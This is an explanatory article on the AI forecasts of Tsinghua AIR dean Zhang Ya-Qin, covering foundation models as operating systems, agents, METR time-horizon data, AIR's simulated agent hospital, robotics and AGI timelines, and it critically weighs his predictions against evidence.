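# Zhang Ya-Qin's forecasts on foundation models, agents and artificial general intelligence

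## Who Zhang Ya-Qin is and where the forecasts come from

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, often spelled Zhang Yaqin) is a computer scientist, a former technology executive and the founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He received his doctorate from George Washington University in 1989 and returned to China in 1999 as chief scientist of Microsoft's new research laboratory there. He took charge of the laboratory in 2000, remained its head when it became Microsoft Research Asia in 2001, and chaired Microsoft's China company from 2007, according to Tsinghua University's alumni magazine (2023). From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Since 2018 he has also chaired the industry alliance around Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Zhang Ya-Qin*. He joined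 Tsinghua two months after announcing his retirement from Baidu, and AIR formally opened on 1 December 2020, according to Bo's *独家对话张亚勤* ("An exclusive conversation with Zhang Yaqin").

Since 2023 Zhang has made public forecasts about artificial intelligence. He predicts that large models will be the operating system of the AI era, that software agents will replace most apps, that AI will spread from the digital world to the physical and then the biological one, and that artificial general intelligence is 15 to 20 years away. He has also signed international statements on AI risk, and uses his forecasts to argue that safety work should start now.

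Three other people named Zhang speak publicly about AI in China. Zhang Hongjiang, another Microsoft veteran, founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang Peng is chief executive of the model developer Zhipu and the subject of Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Zhang Bo is probably the easiest to confuse with Zhang Ya-Qin, because he is honorary director of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from AIR. Both men have also appeared at graduation ceremonies of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, Zhang Ya-Qin at one covered in Tsinghua SEM (2023) and Zhang Bo at one covered in Tsinghua SEM (2025). AIR's own English news page *2023 Summer Davos* (2023) adds to the confusion by giving Zhang Ya-Qin's employer as the "Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AIR)".

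### The vocabulary of the forecasts

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then use as the base for many applications. Zhang usually calls it a "large model". AIR's BioMedGPT is a small example. Its developers trained it on proteins, genes, cells, scientific papers and patents, and they can adapt it to several jobs, such as predicting a protein's structure or how a drug molecule binds to the protein.

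Large models convert their input into a common unit, the token, whether the input is text, an image, a laser scan of a road or a protein. This lets one kind of model process all of it. Zhang (2024), *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of artificial intelligence"), is the most systematic statement of the forecasts. In it, Zhang treats tokens and scaling laws as the two core elements of large models.

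A scaling law is an observed pattern in which models improve predictably with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computing power. In its simplest form, the model's error $L$ falls as a power of the computing $C$ used for training, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Every tenfold increase in computing then cuts the error by the same proportion. Researchers have measured this trend, but it is not guaranteed to continue.

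An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out in several steps using tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. In 2024, Zhang described agents as planning their own tasks, writing code and using other software.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most definitions describe AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Zhang uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to pass a "new Turing test" in all three of these domains: digital (language, images, sound and video), physical (robots and vehicles) and biological (bodies, brains and drugs). This extends the original Turing test, in which a person converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine.

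The forecasts about machines use two more terms. L4 is the level of driving automation at which a car needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. A "ChatGPT moment" is when a technology suddenly works well enough for the public to notice. For driverless cars, Zhang defined it more exactly as when they drive as well as an experienced human in one large city with complex traffic.

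### The record, 2023 to 2026

The earliest dated statement is in CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023), a video of under two minutes from the Chinese state broadcaster. In June 2023 Zhang sat on a panel at the Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's meeting in Tianjin. Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯* (2023) has the transcript in English. The alumni-magazine interview took place soon afterwards, since Zhang mentions in it that the Tianjin meeting has just closed.

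Most of the numbers come from two texts from 2024. One is an undated compilation of Zhang's views from Tsinghua AIR. In it, Zhang refers to a meeting on AI safety on "10 March this year", which puts the text in the spring of 2024. The other is the speech of 6 June 2024, which contains numbered lists of predictions.

Zhang spoke often in 2025, including to scholarship students in Hong Kong, a talk AIR summarised in *Ya-Qin Zhang: Thriving in the Age of AI* (2025). In June Zhang spoke at the Taihu Dialogue, AIR's annual forum in Wuxi. AIR announced the speech in *Ya-Qin Zhang: Random Thoughts on AI* (2025). In September Zhang discussed a new book, *Emergence of Intelligence*, with the economist Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund. Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025) is an English account of their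 discussion. In November Zhang gave a keynote to young leaders, which the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank, covered in *未来,每个人、每个设备都将拥有智能体* ("In future every person and every device will have an agent"). In December Zhang spoke at MEET2026, a technology conference.

The last three sources are interviews from 2026. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, published *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*. Hai (2026) wrote *对话张亚勤* ("A conversation with Zhang Yaqin") for the business outlet Waves. The *China Economic Times* conducted the third interview, which NetEase published as *AI的起点和终点是帮助更多人* (2026) ("The start and end point of AI is to help more people").

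Where Zhang gave an interval, the last column counts it from the year of the statement.

| Date | Occasion | Prediction | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Video item, CGTN | ChatGPT will reshape the AI industry "in a very profound way" | None |
| 27 June 2023 | Summer Davos panel, Tsinghua AIR | GPT is "an operating system for AI" and a pathway to AGI; all apps and models will need rewriting | None |
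| Summer 2023 | Alumni magazine, Tsinghua University | In five years AI will beat humans at solving problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry | 2028 |
| Spring 2024 | Compiled views, Tsinghua AIR | AGI may take ten or even twenty years | 2034–2044 |
| | | Within ten years driverless cars will be normal on the roads, and robots will outnumber people | By 2034 |
| 6 June 2024 | Speech, Zhang | AGI in 15–20 years | 2039–2044 |
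| | | AI passes the new Turing test in the digital domain in 0–5 years, the physical in 0–10, the biological in 0–20 | By 2029, 2034 and 2044 |
| | | New technology may overturn today's main model designs, including the transformer behind most language models, within five years | By 2029 |
| | | Driverless cars have their "ChatGPT moment" in 2025; 10% of new cars have L4 ability in 2030 | 2025 and 2030 |
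| April 2025 | Hong Kong address, Tsinghua AIR | The world is entering a cycle in which digital, physical and biological intelligence merge | None |
| 30 September 2025 | Dialogue with Zhu Min, Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance | About 4 years for digital intelligence, 10 for physical, 15–20 for biological | 2029, 2035 and 2040–2045 |
| 19 November 2025 | Keynote, CCG | Every person and every device will have an agent | None |
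| December 2025 | Speech at MEET2026 | Foundation models are the operating system of the AI era, and agents its applications | None |
| 4 June 2026 | Interview, Yicai | A "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI in about five years; robots may eventually outnumber people | About 2031; none for the robots |
| 26 June 2026 | Interview, Hai | General household robots may take more than ten years | After 2036 |
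| | | Of several hundred robot companies, perhaps 20 will be left in three or four years | 2029–2030 |
| 29 October 2026 | Interview, NetEase | Robots may outnumber people in about ten years | About 2036 |
| | | Robots come into wide use in fairly specific industrial or social settings in four to five years | 2030–2031 |

### How far the record can be trusted

Very little of this is Zhang's unedited speech. The closest thing to it is the English transcript of the 2023 panel, where uncorrected errors such as "Vidua" for "Baidu" suggest that little was edited. The Chinese summary on the same page is smoother and includes a comparison missing from the transcript, although AIR labels the transcript as the original text. In the summary, Zhang compares the era of large models to a 42-kilometre marathon in which the runners have only reached the fifth kilometre. Either the transcript is incomplete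 or whoever wrote the summary took the line from somewhere else.

The spring 2024 compilation has a similar problem. The number of synapses per neuron in the human brain is several thousand in one passage and more than ten thousand in a later, almost identically worded one. It looks as though someone combined several interviews without reconciling them. The compilation's "ten or even twenty years" for AGI is best read as a conversational remark, and the "15–20 years" in the June speech as Zhang's considered estimate.

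Translation also introduces some inaccuracies. AIR's Chinese page gives the theme of the 2023 Tianjin meeting as entrepreneurship, but the English version gives it as "Cooperation in a Fragmented World", the theme of the Forum's January meeting in Switzerland. This error is minor, but AIR also translates the forecasts. Zhang's terms have changed too. He called the domain of language and images "information intelligence" in 2024 and "digital intelligence" by 2026, with no evident change of meaning.

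The September 2025 figures come from a third-person English summary, and Hai notes that the June 2026 interview was edited. The difference between "0–5 years" in 2024 and "approximately 4 years" in 2025 is therefore too small to support any conclusion. Differences of five or ten years are large enough to be meaningful, and so is the order in which Zhang expects AGI to arrive in the three domains, which stays the same throughout. Zhang's recollection, in the 2026 interview, of having sorted intelligence into these three kinds ten years earlier calls for more caution, because a memory is weaker evidence than a text dated 2016 would be.

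A larger difficulty is that Zhang gives intervals and almost never probabilities. "AGI in 15–20 years" could mean near certainty that it arrives between 2039 and 2044, or only that those years seem more likely than any others. Most of Zhang's forecasts therefore can't be scored the way many predictions like "70% by 2044" could be. The driving forecasts are the exception, because they specify a year and something to count.

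Zhang also seldom explains where a number comes from, though Zhang does give reasons for the forecasts, some of them good. In the October 2026 interview Zhang names three things that hold AI back in the physical world: data from robots are scarce and scattered, feedback arrives only as fast as real objects move, and there are too few robots for the economies of scale possible in software. This explains why physical AI should come later than digital AI, but not why the gap should be five years rather than fifteen. The intervals are an experienced person's judgement, so how much weight they deserve depends largely on what that experience is and the interests that come with it.

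### AIR's companies and Zhang's stake in the outcome

By June 2026 ten companies had come out of AIR. They had raised about 15 billion yuan at a combined valuation of about 150 billion, according to Hai, who gives no breakdown. The best known include Helixon (华深智药), which uses AI to design drugs, and the robotics company TARS (它石智航). Most of AIR's founders stay on as professors. They take a share in the company in return for their technology, serve as co-founder or chief scientist, and let a hired chief executive run it. AIR also does joint research with more than twenty large firms, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

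This gives Zhang a view of deployment that few academic forecasters have. At the 2023 panel he said that developers of driverless cars never have enough accidents to train on, because the cars are supposed to avoid them. AIR's researchers use generative models to create the rare cases. In October 2026 he said that putting a factory robot on wheels instead of legs saves about a third of the cost. He learned such things by watching products fail or sell, so his forecasts about vehicles and robots are better informed than his forecasts about subjects such as brain implants.

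The same position may influence what Zhang predicts. AIR chose its three research directions (robots and driverless cars, connected devices, and medicine) because it expected AI to have great influence there within five to ten years. So when Zhang forecasts that AI will spread into the physical and biological worlds, he is also describing the institute's research plan and the market its companies hope to sell to. The overlap is clearest in driving. Zhang was president of Baidu while it was developing Apollo, still chairs the Apollo alliance, and expects driving to be the first kind of physical AI to pass the new Turing test. In October 2026 he said that the leading companies' cars were already safer than human drivers. He may well be right, but the claim needs support from someone with weaker ties to the industry.

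Still, if Zhang is biased toward the robotics industry, not all his forecasts show it. Investors in robotics like to hear that robots will outnumber people, in an industry on the scale of ten trillion yuan. They are less likely to welcome what he told Hai shortly before AIR's annual forum, when talking up the sector would have been easy. He predicted that a general household robot was more than ten years away and that all but about twenty of several hundred robot companies would disappear. Asked in the same interview about the 150 billion yuan, he said that a number like that didn't mean much, and that he saw a high valuation as a risk because a company then has more to prove.

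## Foundation models as an operating system and agents as its applications

An operating system sits between a computer's chips and its programs. Chipmakers design for the systems that sell, and developers write separate versions of a program for Windows, iOS and Android. Zhang claims that the foundation model now holds this position. In the spring 2024 text from Tsinghua AIR, he names Windows and Linux as the milestones of the PC era and iOS and Android as those of the mobile era, and says ChatGPT gave AI its own operating system. If he is right, chipmakers will design for large models, and developers will build nearly all software on top of them.

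Zhang places two kinds of smaller model above the foundation model. Industry-specific models are foundation models that a bank or a hospital group adapts with its own data. Small models run on a phone, a car or a factory sensor, where a distant data centre would be too slow. Applications form the top layer. At first these were business software and mobile apps, but in October 2025 Zhang replaced them with agents. The change is significant because a company with a travel app would previously have rebuilt it on a model and kept its customers, whereas in the later scheme the customer's agent books the trip without anyone opening the app.

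### How many foundation models will survive

Zhang expects no more than ten foundation models to survive worldwide, about half of them Chinese and half American. In a late 2025 editorial for a Chinese science journal, he predicted that consolidation would leave eight to ten companies of global influence by 2026, three or four of them Chinese. In the June 2026 interview with Hai, he gave no date and said only that three or four large-model companies might eventually be left in China.

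With less than a month of 2026 to go, the shake-out in China has not happened. Headlines from two days in September, published alongside TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026), reported that ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao had passed 200 million daily users, that Xiaomi had released new open models, and that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were announcing AI products or infrastructure. Those are five companies, not counting start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "global influence" means, and Zhang gives no threshold of users, revenue or test scores. He gives no market shares either, although an industry with ten equal suppliers would be very different from one with a giant and nine small rivals.

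DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released R1 in January 2025, strongly influenced Zhang's forecast about open models. R1 was a reasoning model that anyone could download, and it cost far less to use than its American rivals. Zhang treats it as a turning point, and in the editorial he expects Chinese companies to keep competing in the same way, by using chips more efficiently, trying designs other than the transformer, and charging low prices. He expects the industry to settle at about 80% open source and 20% closed.

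But 80% of what? If Zhang is counting models, the open share is probably above 80% already, because anyone can publish a modified copy of an open model. If he means revenue, it is probably far lower. The two companies whose revenue growth he called unprecedented in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly sell access to closed models. (Open models also complicate the shutdown rules that Zhang supports.)

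In the 2024 text, Zhang says that the mobile internet brought at least ten times the opportunity of the PC, and that AI will bring at least 100 times the PC's and ten times mobile's. His AI forecast reuses the PC-to-mobile ratio, the only one he observed. He doesn't say whether "opportunity" means revenue, profit or market value, so nobody can check the figure. His view of the timing is more useful. In June 2026 he compared AI to the internet of 1998 or 1999, when the technology was real but many of its star companies would soon disappear. He thinks the next two or three years will show whether the technology giants can earn back what they are spending on chips and data centres.

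### Can a model lock in its users?

Windows stayed dominant on the PC because people who switched to another system had to give up their programs, and developers kept writing for Windows because it had the users. Applications are much less tied to a particular foundation model. An application sends the model text and gets text back, and many suppliers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can often switch supplier by changing a web address and the name of the model.

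The best models are also close in quality. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164. A company can sensibly use one model for mathematics and another for code, but hardly anyone runs two operating systems on one phone.

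Switching an agent to a new model takes more than changing a line of code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has to make this switch for every model it evaluates, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work. Staff debug the new model's interface, choose a scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), and adjust it until failures unrelated to the model's ability stop. Including the test itself, this takes at least a week or two. A business would also have to move the records and permissions its agents had built up. If lock-in develops, it will probably come more from this surrounding software than from the model.

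Some of Zhang's remarks fit this picture better than they fit his analogy. 中金在线's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026) ("Exploring AI 2026 launches: Yang Lan talks to Zhang Yaqin") covers a June 2026 conversation in which he told the broadcaster Yang Lan that today's leading AI company might rank differently within six months, and that the largest one in five years might be one nobody has heard of yet. Windows, by contrast, has led on the PC for more than three decades. Even ten survivors would be a lot for an operating system, since the PC market settled on one dominant system and the phone market on two.

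The economics differ too. An extra copy of Windows costs Microsoft almost nothing, but a model uses chips and electricity every time it answers. Zhang himself pointed out in 2024 that some suppliers lost more money the more people used their models. The analogy correctly describes the model's place in the technology stack, but it is a poor guide to who will make money at that layer.

### From apps to agents

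A chatbot can explain how to change a flight, and an app can give the traveller a form to fill in. An agent takes the goal, checks the traveller's calendar, finds a later flight, moves the hotel booking and asks for approval before it pays. In the editorial, Zhang describes the move to agents as a shift from producing content to pursuing goals, and he sees agents as the route to AGI. In 2024 he also described agents that improve themselves and build their own next version.

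Zhang calls the result the Internet of agents, a network in which agents deal with one another and replace most apps and business software. "Replace" is probably too strong, because an airline, for example, still needs a system that tracks which seats are free. The agent makes the app's screen unnecessary, which seriously threatens any company that earns its money from advertisements on that screen. Such companies have good reason to block other people's agents, and Zhang does not address this problem in his forecast.

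Use in 2026 was still small. According to the industry report that TechNode covers, there were 4.95 million active agents in China and 79.4 million worldwide, or about one for every hundred people. The report's projections for 2030 are 197 million and 2.2 billion. These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an active agent, but the 2030 projection is well short of Zhang's undated prediction that every person and every device will have an agent.

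### AIR's agent hospital

AIR has built a small Internet of agents. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang co-wrote, describes a simulated hospital in which language models play all the doctors, nurses and patients. It has 42 doctors, four nurses and 32 departments, covers 339 diseases, and can have as many patients as the researchers want. A patient falls ill at home, describes the symptoms to a nurse, registers, sees a doctor, has tests and goes home with medicine. Patients who don't recover return to the hospital and report that they are still ill.

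The software creates each patient by first picking a disease, for example shingles. A language model with a medical reference base then fills in a plausible age, a history of chickenpox, a painful rash and matching test results, and another agent checks them. The doctor sees everything except the name of the disease.

The doctors improve by adding to two sets of notes, while the language model behind them never changes. Successful cases go into the first set, where doctors can look them up when a similar patient arrives. After a failure, the doctor compares its decision with the correct one, writes a rule for avoiding the mistake and tries again. The rule goes into the second set only if it works. One doctor that had confused shingles with chickenpox wrote a rule listing features that distinguish them.

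For each department, the researchers generated 20,000 patients for training and 200 for testing on each of three tasks: choosing tests, making a diagnosis and recommending treatment. Diagnostic accuracy rose as the doctors treated more patients. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the doctors scored 92.2%, against 88.2% for the underlying model and 91.5% for the best competing method. AIR had publicised a first version that scored 93.06%, but only on the questions about respiratory disease. That version had seen nearly 10,000 virtual patients, which AIR equates to about two years of a human doctor's work.

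MedQA is less of a real-world test than Li and colleagues suggest, because its questions already contain the relevant facts, while a real doctor has to get them from a patient who may be confused, frightened or suffering from three things at once. The simulated patients are also generated by a language model, so a doctor agent that treats thousands of them may partly be learning how the model writes a case of shingles. The correct diagnosis is also always available in the simulated hospital. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, since real doctors often never hear whether a treatment worked, but it also means that the agents learn from feedback that a real hospital couldn't give them.

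*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of such systems, also warns that success with simulated cases does not show that a system is clinically valid. Scores also vary a lot between simulations. In *OpenHospital* (2026), a later simulated hospital, diagnostic accuracy rose only from 48% to 57% over 22 rounds of training. The agent hospital is decent evidence that agents can learn from experience without retraining, but only a trial with real patients could show how well they would treat them.

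### The seven-month doubling

As his main evidence that agents are improving quickly, Zhang writes in the 2025 editorial that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months and that its accuracy has passed the key threshold of 50%. An English transcript of his remarks has "tripled" instead of "doubled", but the editorial is more reliable because it is his own text.

He names no source, but both numbers match METR's research. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all to do with software, that take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of them and gave the same tasks to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model they then fitted a curve for the probability $p$ of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

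$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. Each model has its own fitted $h$ and $\beta$. When a task is as long as $h$, the term in brackets is zero, so $p$ is 50% for every model. Kwa and colleagues call $h$ the 50% time horizon.

METR set the success rate at 50% and measured the length of the tasks each model could complete at that rate. GPT-2 reached 50% in 2019 on tasks that take a person two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached it in 2025 on tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, so agents' 50% accuracy is not new. Zhang's claim can be read more charitably as referring to the whole task set, of which the best models of 2025 completed about half and older models far less. But that figure depends on the mix of tasks, and adding longer ones would lower it.

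The seven-month figure matches the original paper, which found a doubling time of 207 days, but it has since proved too slow. In a January 2026 revision with more tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023. The faulty transcript's figure of tripling every seven months is closer to this than the figure in Zhang's own text, because it means doubling every 4.4 months, or about 134 days.

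The newest figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who had expected slower progress, gives figures for early 2026. The last column of the table starts from o3 and applies Zhang's doubling time of seven months.

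| Model | METR's figure published | 50% time horizon | Seven-month doubling would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | (starting point) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | 12 hours |

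The estimates for individual models are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge it, and METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

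Zhang is therefore right that task length is growing exponentially, and if anything he understates the speed. It is much less clear that agents will replace apps as a result. A 50% success rate is too low for a banking app, for example. Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, which would reduce a horizon of one 40-hour week to between seven and ten hours if the ratio still holds. Small errors also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, has only about an even chance of completing a 70-step job.

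METR's tasks also differ from most work in that they come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. METR timed people who were new to the code they worked on, and in one comparison such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

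Tests on real work lead to the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios depend on Naam's own conversion of one kind of score into another, but a gap that large would be hard to dismiss.

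### The firm of tokens, agents and people

Zhang still expects companies to reorganise around agents. In the "TAP" model he described to Yang Lan, the future firm consists of tokens, agents and people. The firm presumably buys tokens from a model supplier, much as it buys electricity. Agents take over standardised, repetitive and dangerous work, while people invent, make decisions and create value. Zhang thinks this could bring shorter hours and higher pay, as earlier industrial revolutions did.

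METR's results support a division of labour, but they suggest that a firm should consider how easily it can check a piece of work before considering how dull the work is. Agents are better at programming than at almost anything else because a computer can check the result, even though programming is neither repetitive nor dangerous.

It also has to pay for the tokens. In the 2025 editorial Zhang writes that the cost of running a model falls to a tenth each year, while the computing that agents need grows tenfold. He likens the two trends to the opening blades of a pair of scissors, with costs falling as abilities rise. But a bill is price times quantity. If the price changes by a factor $p$ each year and the quantity by a factor $q$, the bill after $n$ years is

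$$C_n = C_0\,(pq)^n$$

With Zhang's figures, $pq = \tfrac{1}{10} \times 10 = 1$, so the agent can do more every year while its running cost stays the same. But if prices fell only to a fifth of the previous year's level, the bill would double annually and be eight times as high after three years.

If the cost of running each agent stayed level while the number of agents in China grew from 4.95 million to 197 million, as in the projections TechNode reports, total spending on them would rise about fortyfold by 2030. The same projections have China's whole market for AI computing only quadrupling between 2025 and 2030. Both projections can hold only if agents now account for no more than about a tenth of that market, or if the cost of running each one falls.

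## Three kinds of intelligence and the date of AGI

Software agents belong to the digital domain, the first of the three in Zhang's timetable. The physical domain includes vehicles, robots, power stations and telephone networks. The biological domain includes brain-computer interfaces, which let a computer read or stimulate the nervous system. In June 2026 Zhang told Yicai that most AI in use was still digital and had not yet substantially entered the physical world.

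In June 2024 Zhang expected AI to pass the new Turing test in the digital domain by 2029, in the physical by 2034 and in the biological by 2044. AGI needs all three passes, so it arrives with the last of them:

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max(T_{\text{digital}},\ T_{\text{physical}},\ T_{\text{biological}})$$

Under this definition, a better chatbot brings AGI no closer unless it also speeds up work on robots and biology. All three intervals in the schedule start at zero years, which would allow AGI immediately, yet Zhang put AGI at least 15 years away. This inconsistency was gone by March 2025, when he estimated that biology would take about 15 to 20 years.

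### What counts as a pass

According to the spring 2024 compilation from Tsinghua AIR, Zhang thinks ChatGPT was the first system to pass Turing's original test. He doesn't specify a judge, duration or pass mark for the new test, except in driving, where the car must be at least ten times safer than human drivers and feel to its passengers like an experienced driver. Anyone could tell such a car from a human driver by its accident record, so the driving test keeps little of Turing's idea of imitation and instead requires the car to be better than people.

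The biological test is harder to understand. People hold conversations, drive cars and design drugs, so a tester can compare a machine with them. But no human can read another person's nerve signals and use them to move an artificial hand, and Zhang doesn't explain what a machine that does this would have to match. This is a serious gap because the biological domain determines his date for AGI.

Zhang has also used a second definition. In March 2025 he told the *Global Times* that AGI means outperforming the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks, and put that majority at over 95% (Chen, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, "Zhang Yaqin speaks to the *Global Times* at Boao"). This definition is easier to score. Hardly any of the tasks people do involve a brain implant, so by Zhang's own timetable AI should meet the 95% standard at about the time it passes the physical test, in the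 mid-2030s. He nevertheless forecast the same 15 to 20 years for it.

A recent result shows how much the date of AGI depends on the definition chosen. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. In 2023 Zhang had predicted that AI would beat humans at solving problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry within five years, so AI was well ahead of his schedule in mathematics. Yet no AI system can run a household, so by Zhang's definition AGI has not arrived.

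Zhang's definition of intelligence is too strict. A paralysed mathematician can't run a household unaided, yet nobody concludes that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. The definition works better as a measure of how far AI has reached into the world, which is what matters to someone who wants to know when machines will do most kinds of work.

### Why robots and bodies come later

Internet users spent more than 20 years producing text, pictures and video that developers could use to train models. Zhang said in the October 2026 interview on NetEase that no such archive exists for robots, and that those who own robot data use different formats and don't share the data. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, good data is plentiful and structured.

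Robots also learn slowly because they have to move. Atoms don't follow Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Zhang told Hai that extra computing power alone won't solve the control of a joint or a hand. Slow feedback and small fleets make each other worse. If one attempt at a task takes $\tau$ seconds, a fleet of $N$ robots working round the clock makes

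$$D = \frac{86{,}400\,N}{\tau}$$

attempts a day. At ten seconds an attempt, a single robot needs more than three years to make ten million, while a thousand robots need little more than a day. But few customers will buy a thousand robots that can't yet do the job.

Zhang sees three ways around the data shortage. Developers can film people's work from their own point of view, let robots gather data themselves, or generate data in a simulator. Skills that work in a simulator often fail in the real world, so AIR's researchers simulate a real place, train the robot in the simulation, test it in the real place and repeat. Driving was an easier place to start because a car moves in two dimensions and developers have already collected a great deal of driving data.

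Biology adds a further delay because drugs have to be tested in people. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun off in 2021 to design drugs with AI, reported in February 2026 more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier model, on the hardest cases of a drug molecule binding to a protein. But it had still not begun its first human trial by October, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

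Zhang is more optimistic about brain-computer interfaces than a 2044 deadline suggests. In 2024 he predicted that within ten years people would play the piano through a machine controlled by their brain waves, and that artificial limbs would write, pour coffee and outrun natural ones. He expected these to be products by then, and expected silicon-based and carbon-based life to merge in 50 to 100 years. A year later he told Chen that a person's IQ might in future be 1,200 instead of 120. That number can only be a figure of speech, because IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 1,200 would be about 73 standard deviations above average.

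Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), puts the first two domains in the same order. 环球网 (2026) reports that on his scale of AGI levels, first presented in 2024, AI surpasses people in thinking now and in physical action around 2035. The order therefore looks sound, but the reasons for it don't show how long the gaps will be. Better simulators or a cheap, popular robot could shorten the physical stage by years.

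### Two designs for a robot's brain

Developers disagree about which kind of model should control a robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a language model. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, g)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$, $g$ is the instruction and $a_t$ is the action. This approach appeals to developers because they can reuse methods that already work for language. Zhang worries that words describe movement badly. Some developers therefore go straight from vision to action and keep language as an aid.

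A world model instead predicts what will happen next if the robot acts:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

With a good $f$, the robot can try several movements in its model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. It could cope with a kitchen it has never seen if it has learned how cups, water and gravity behave in general.

Huang considers VLAs a sensible choice for companies that need robots to do one well-defined job, such as moving boxes. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute conversation with Huang Tiejun"), he describes a VLA as three models joined together, whereas a world model perceives, understands and predicts actions in a single model. BAAI is pursuing world models because it wants robots that can handle any setting, though Huang says these models are at an early stage. Zhang expects the final method to combine the two. For example, a VLA could propose a few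 plausible movements, and a world model could rule out those that would break a cup.

This unsettled question is one reason forecasts for robots differ so much. Huang expects them to reach human level in everyday work in two to three years. The head of Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, expects their "ChatGPT moment" in one to two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), though Unitree has a commercial interest in predicting fast progress. Zhang's forecast of five years for physical AI looks cautious beside these.

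### How much of the gap is definition?

Zhang expects AGI far later than the leading American laboratories do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026) ("DeepMind's co-founder warns"). DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and Legg's "minimal" version needs only the abilities that people typically have. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, shortened his forecast in October 2026 from 3–5 years to 2–3 years.

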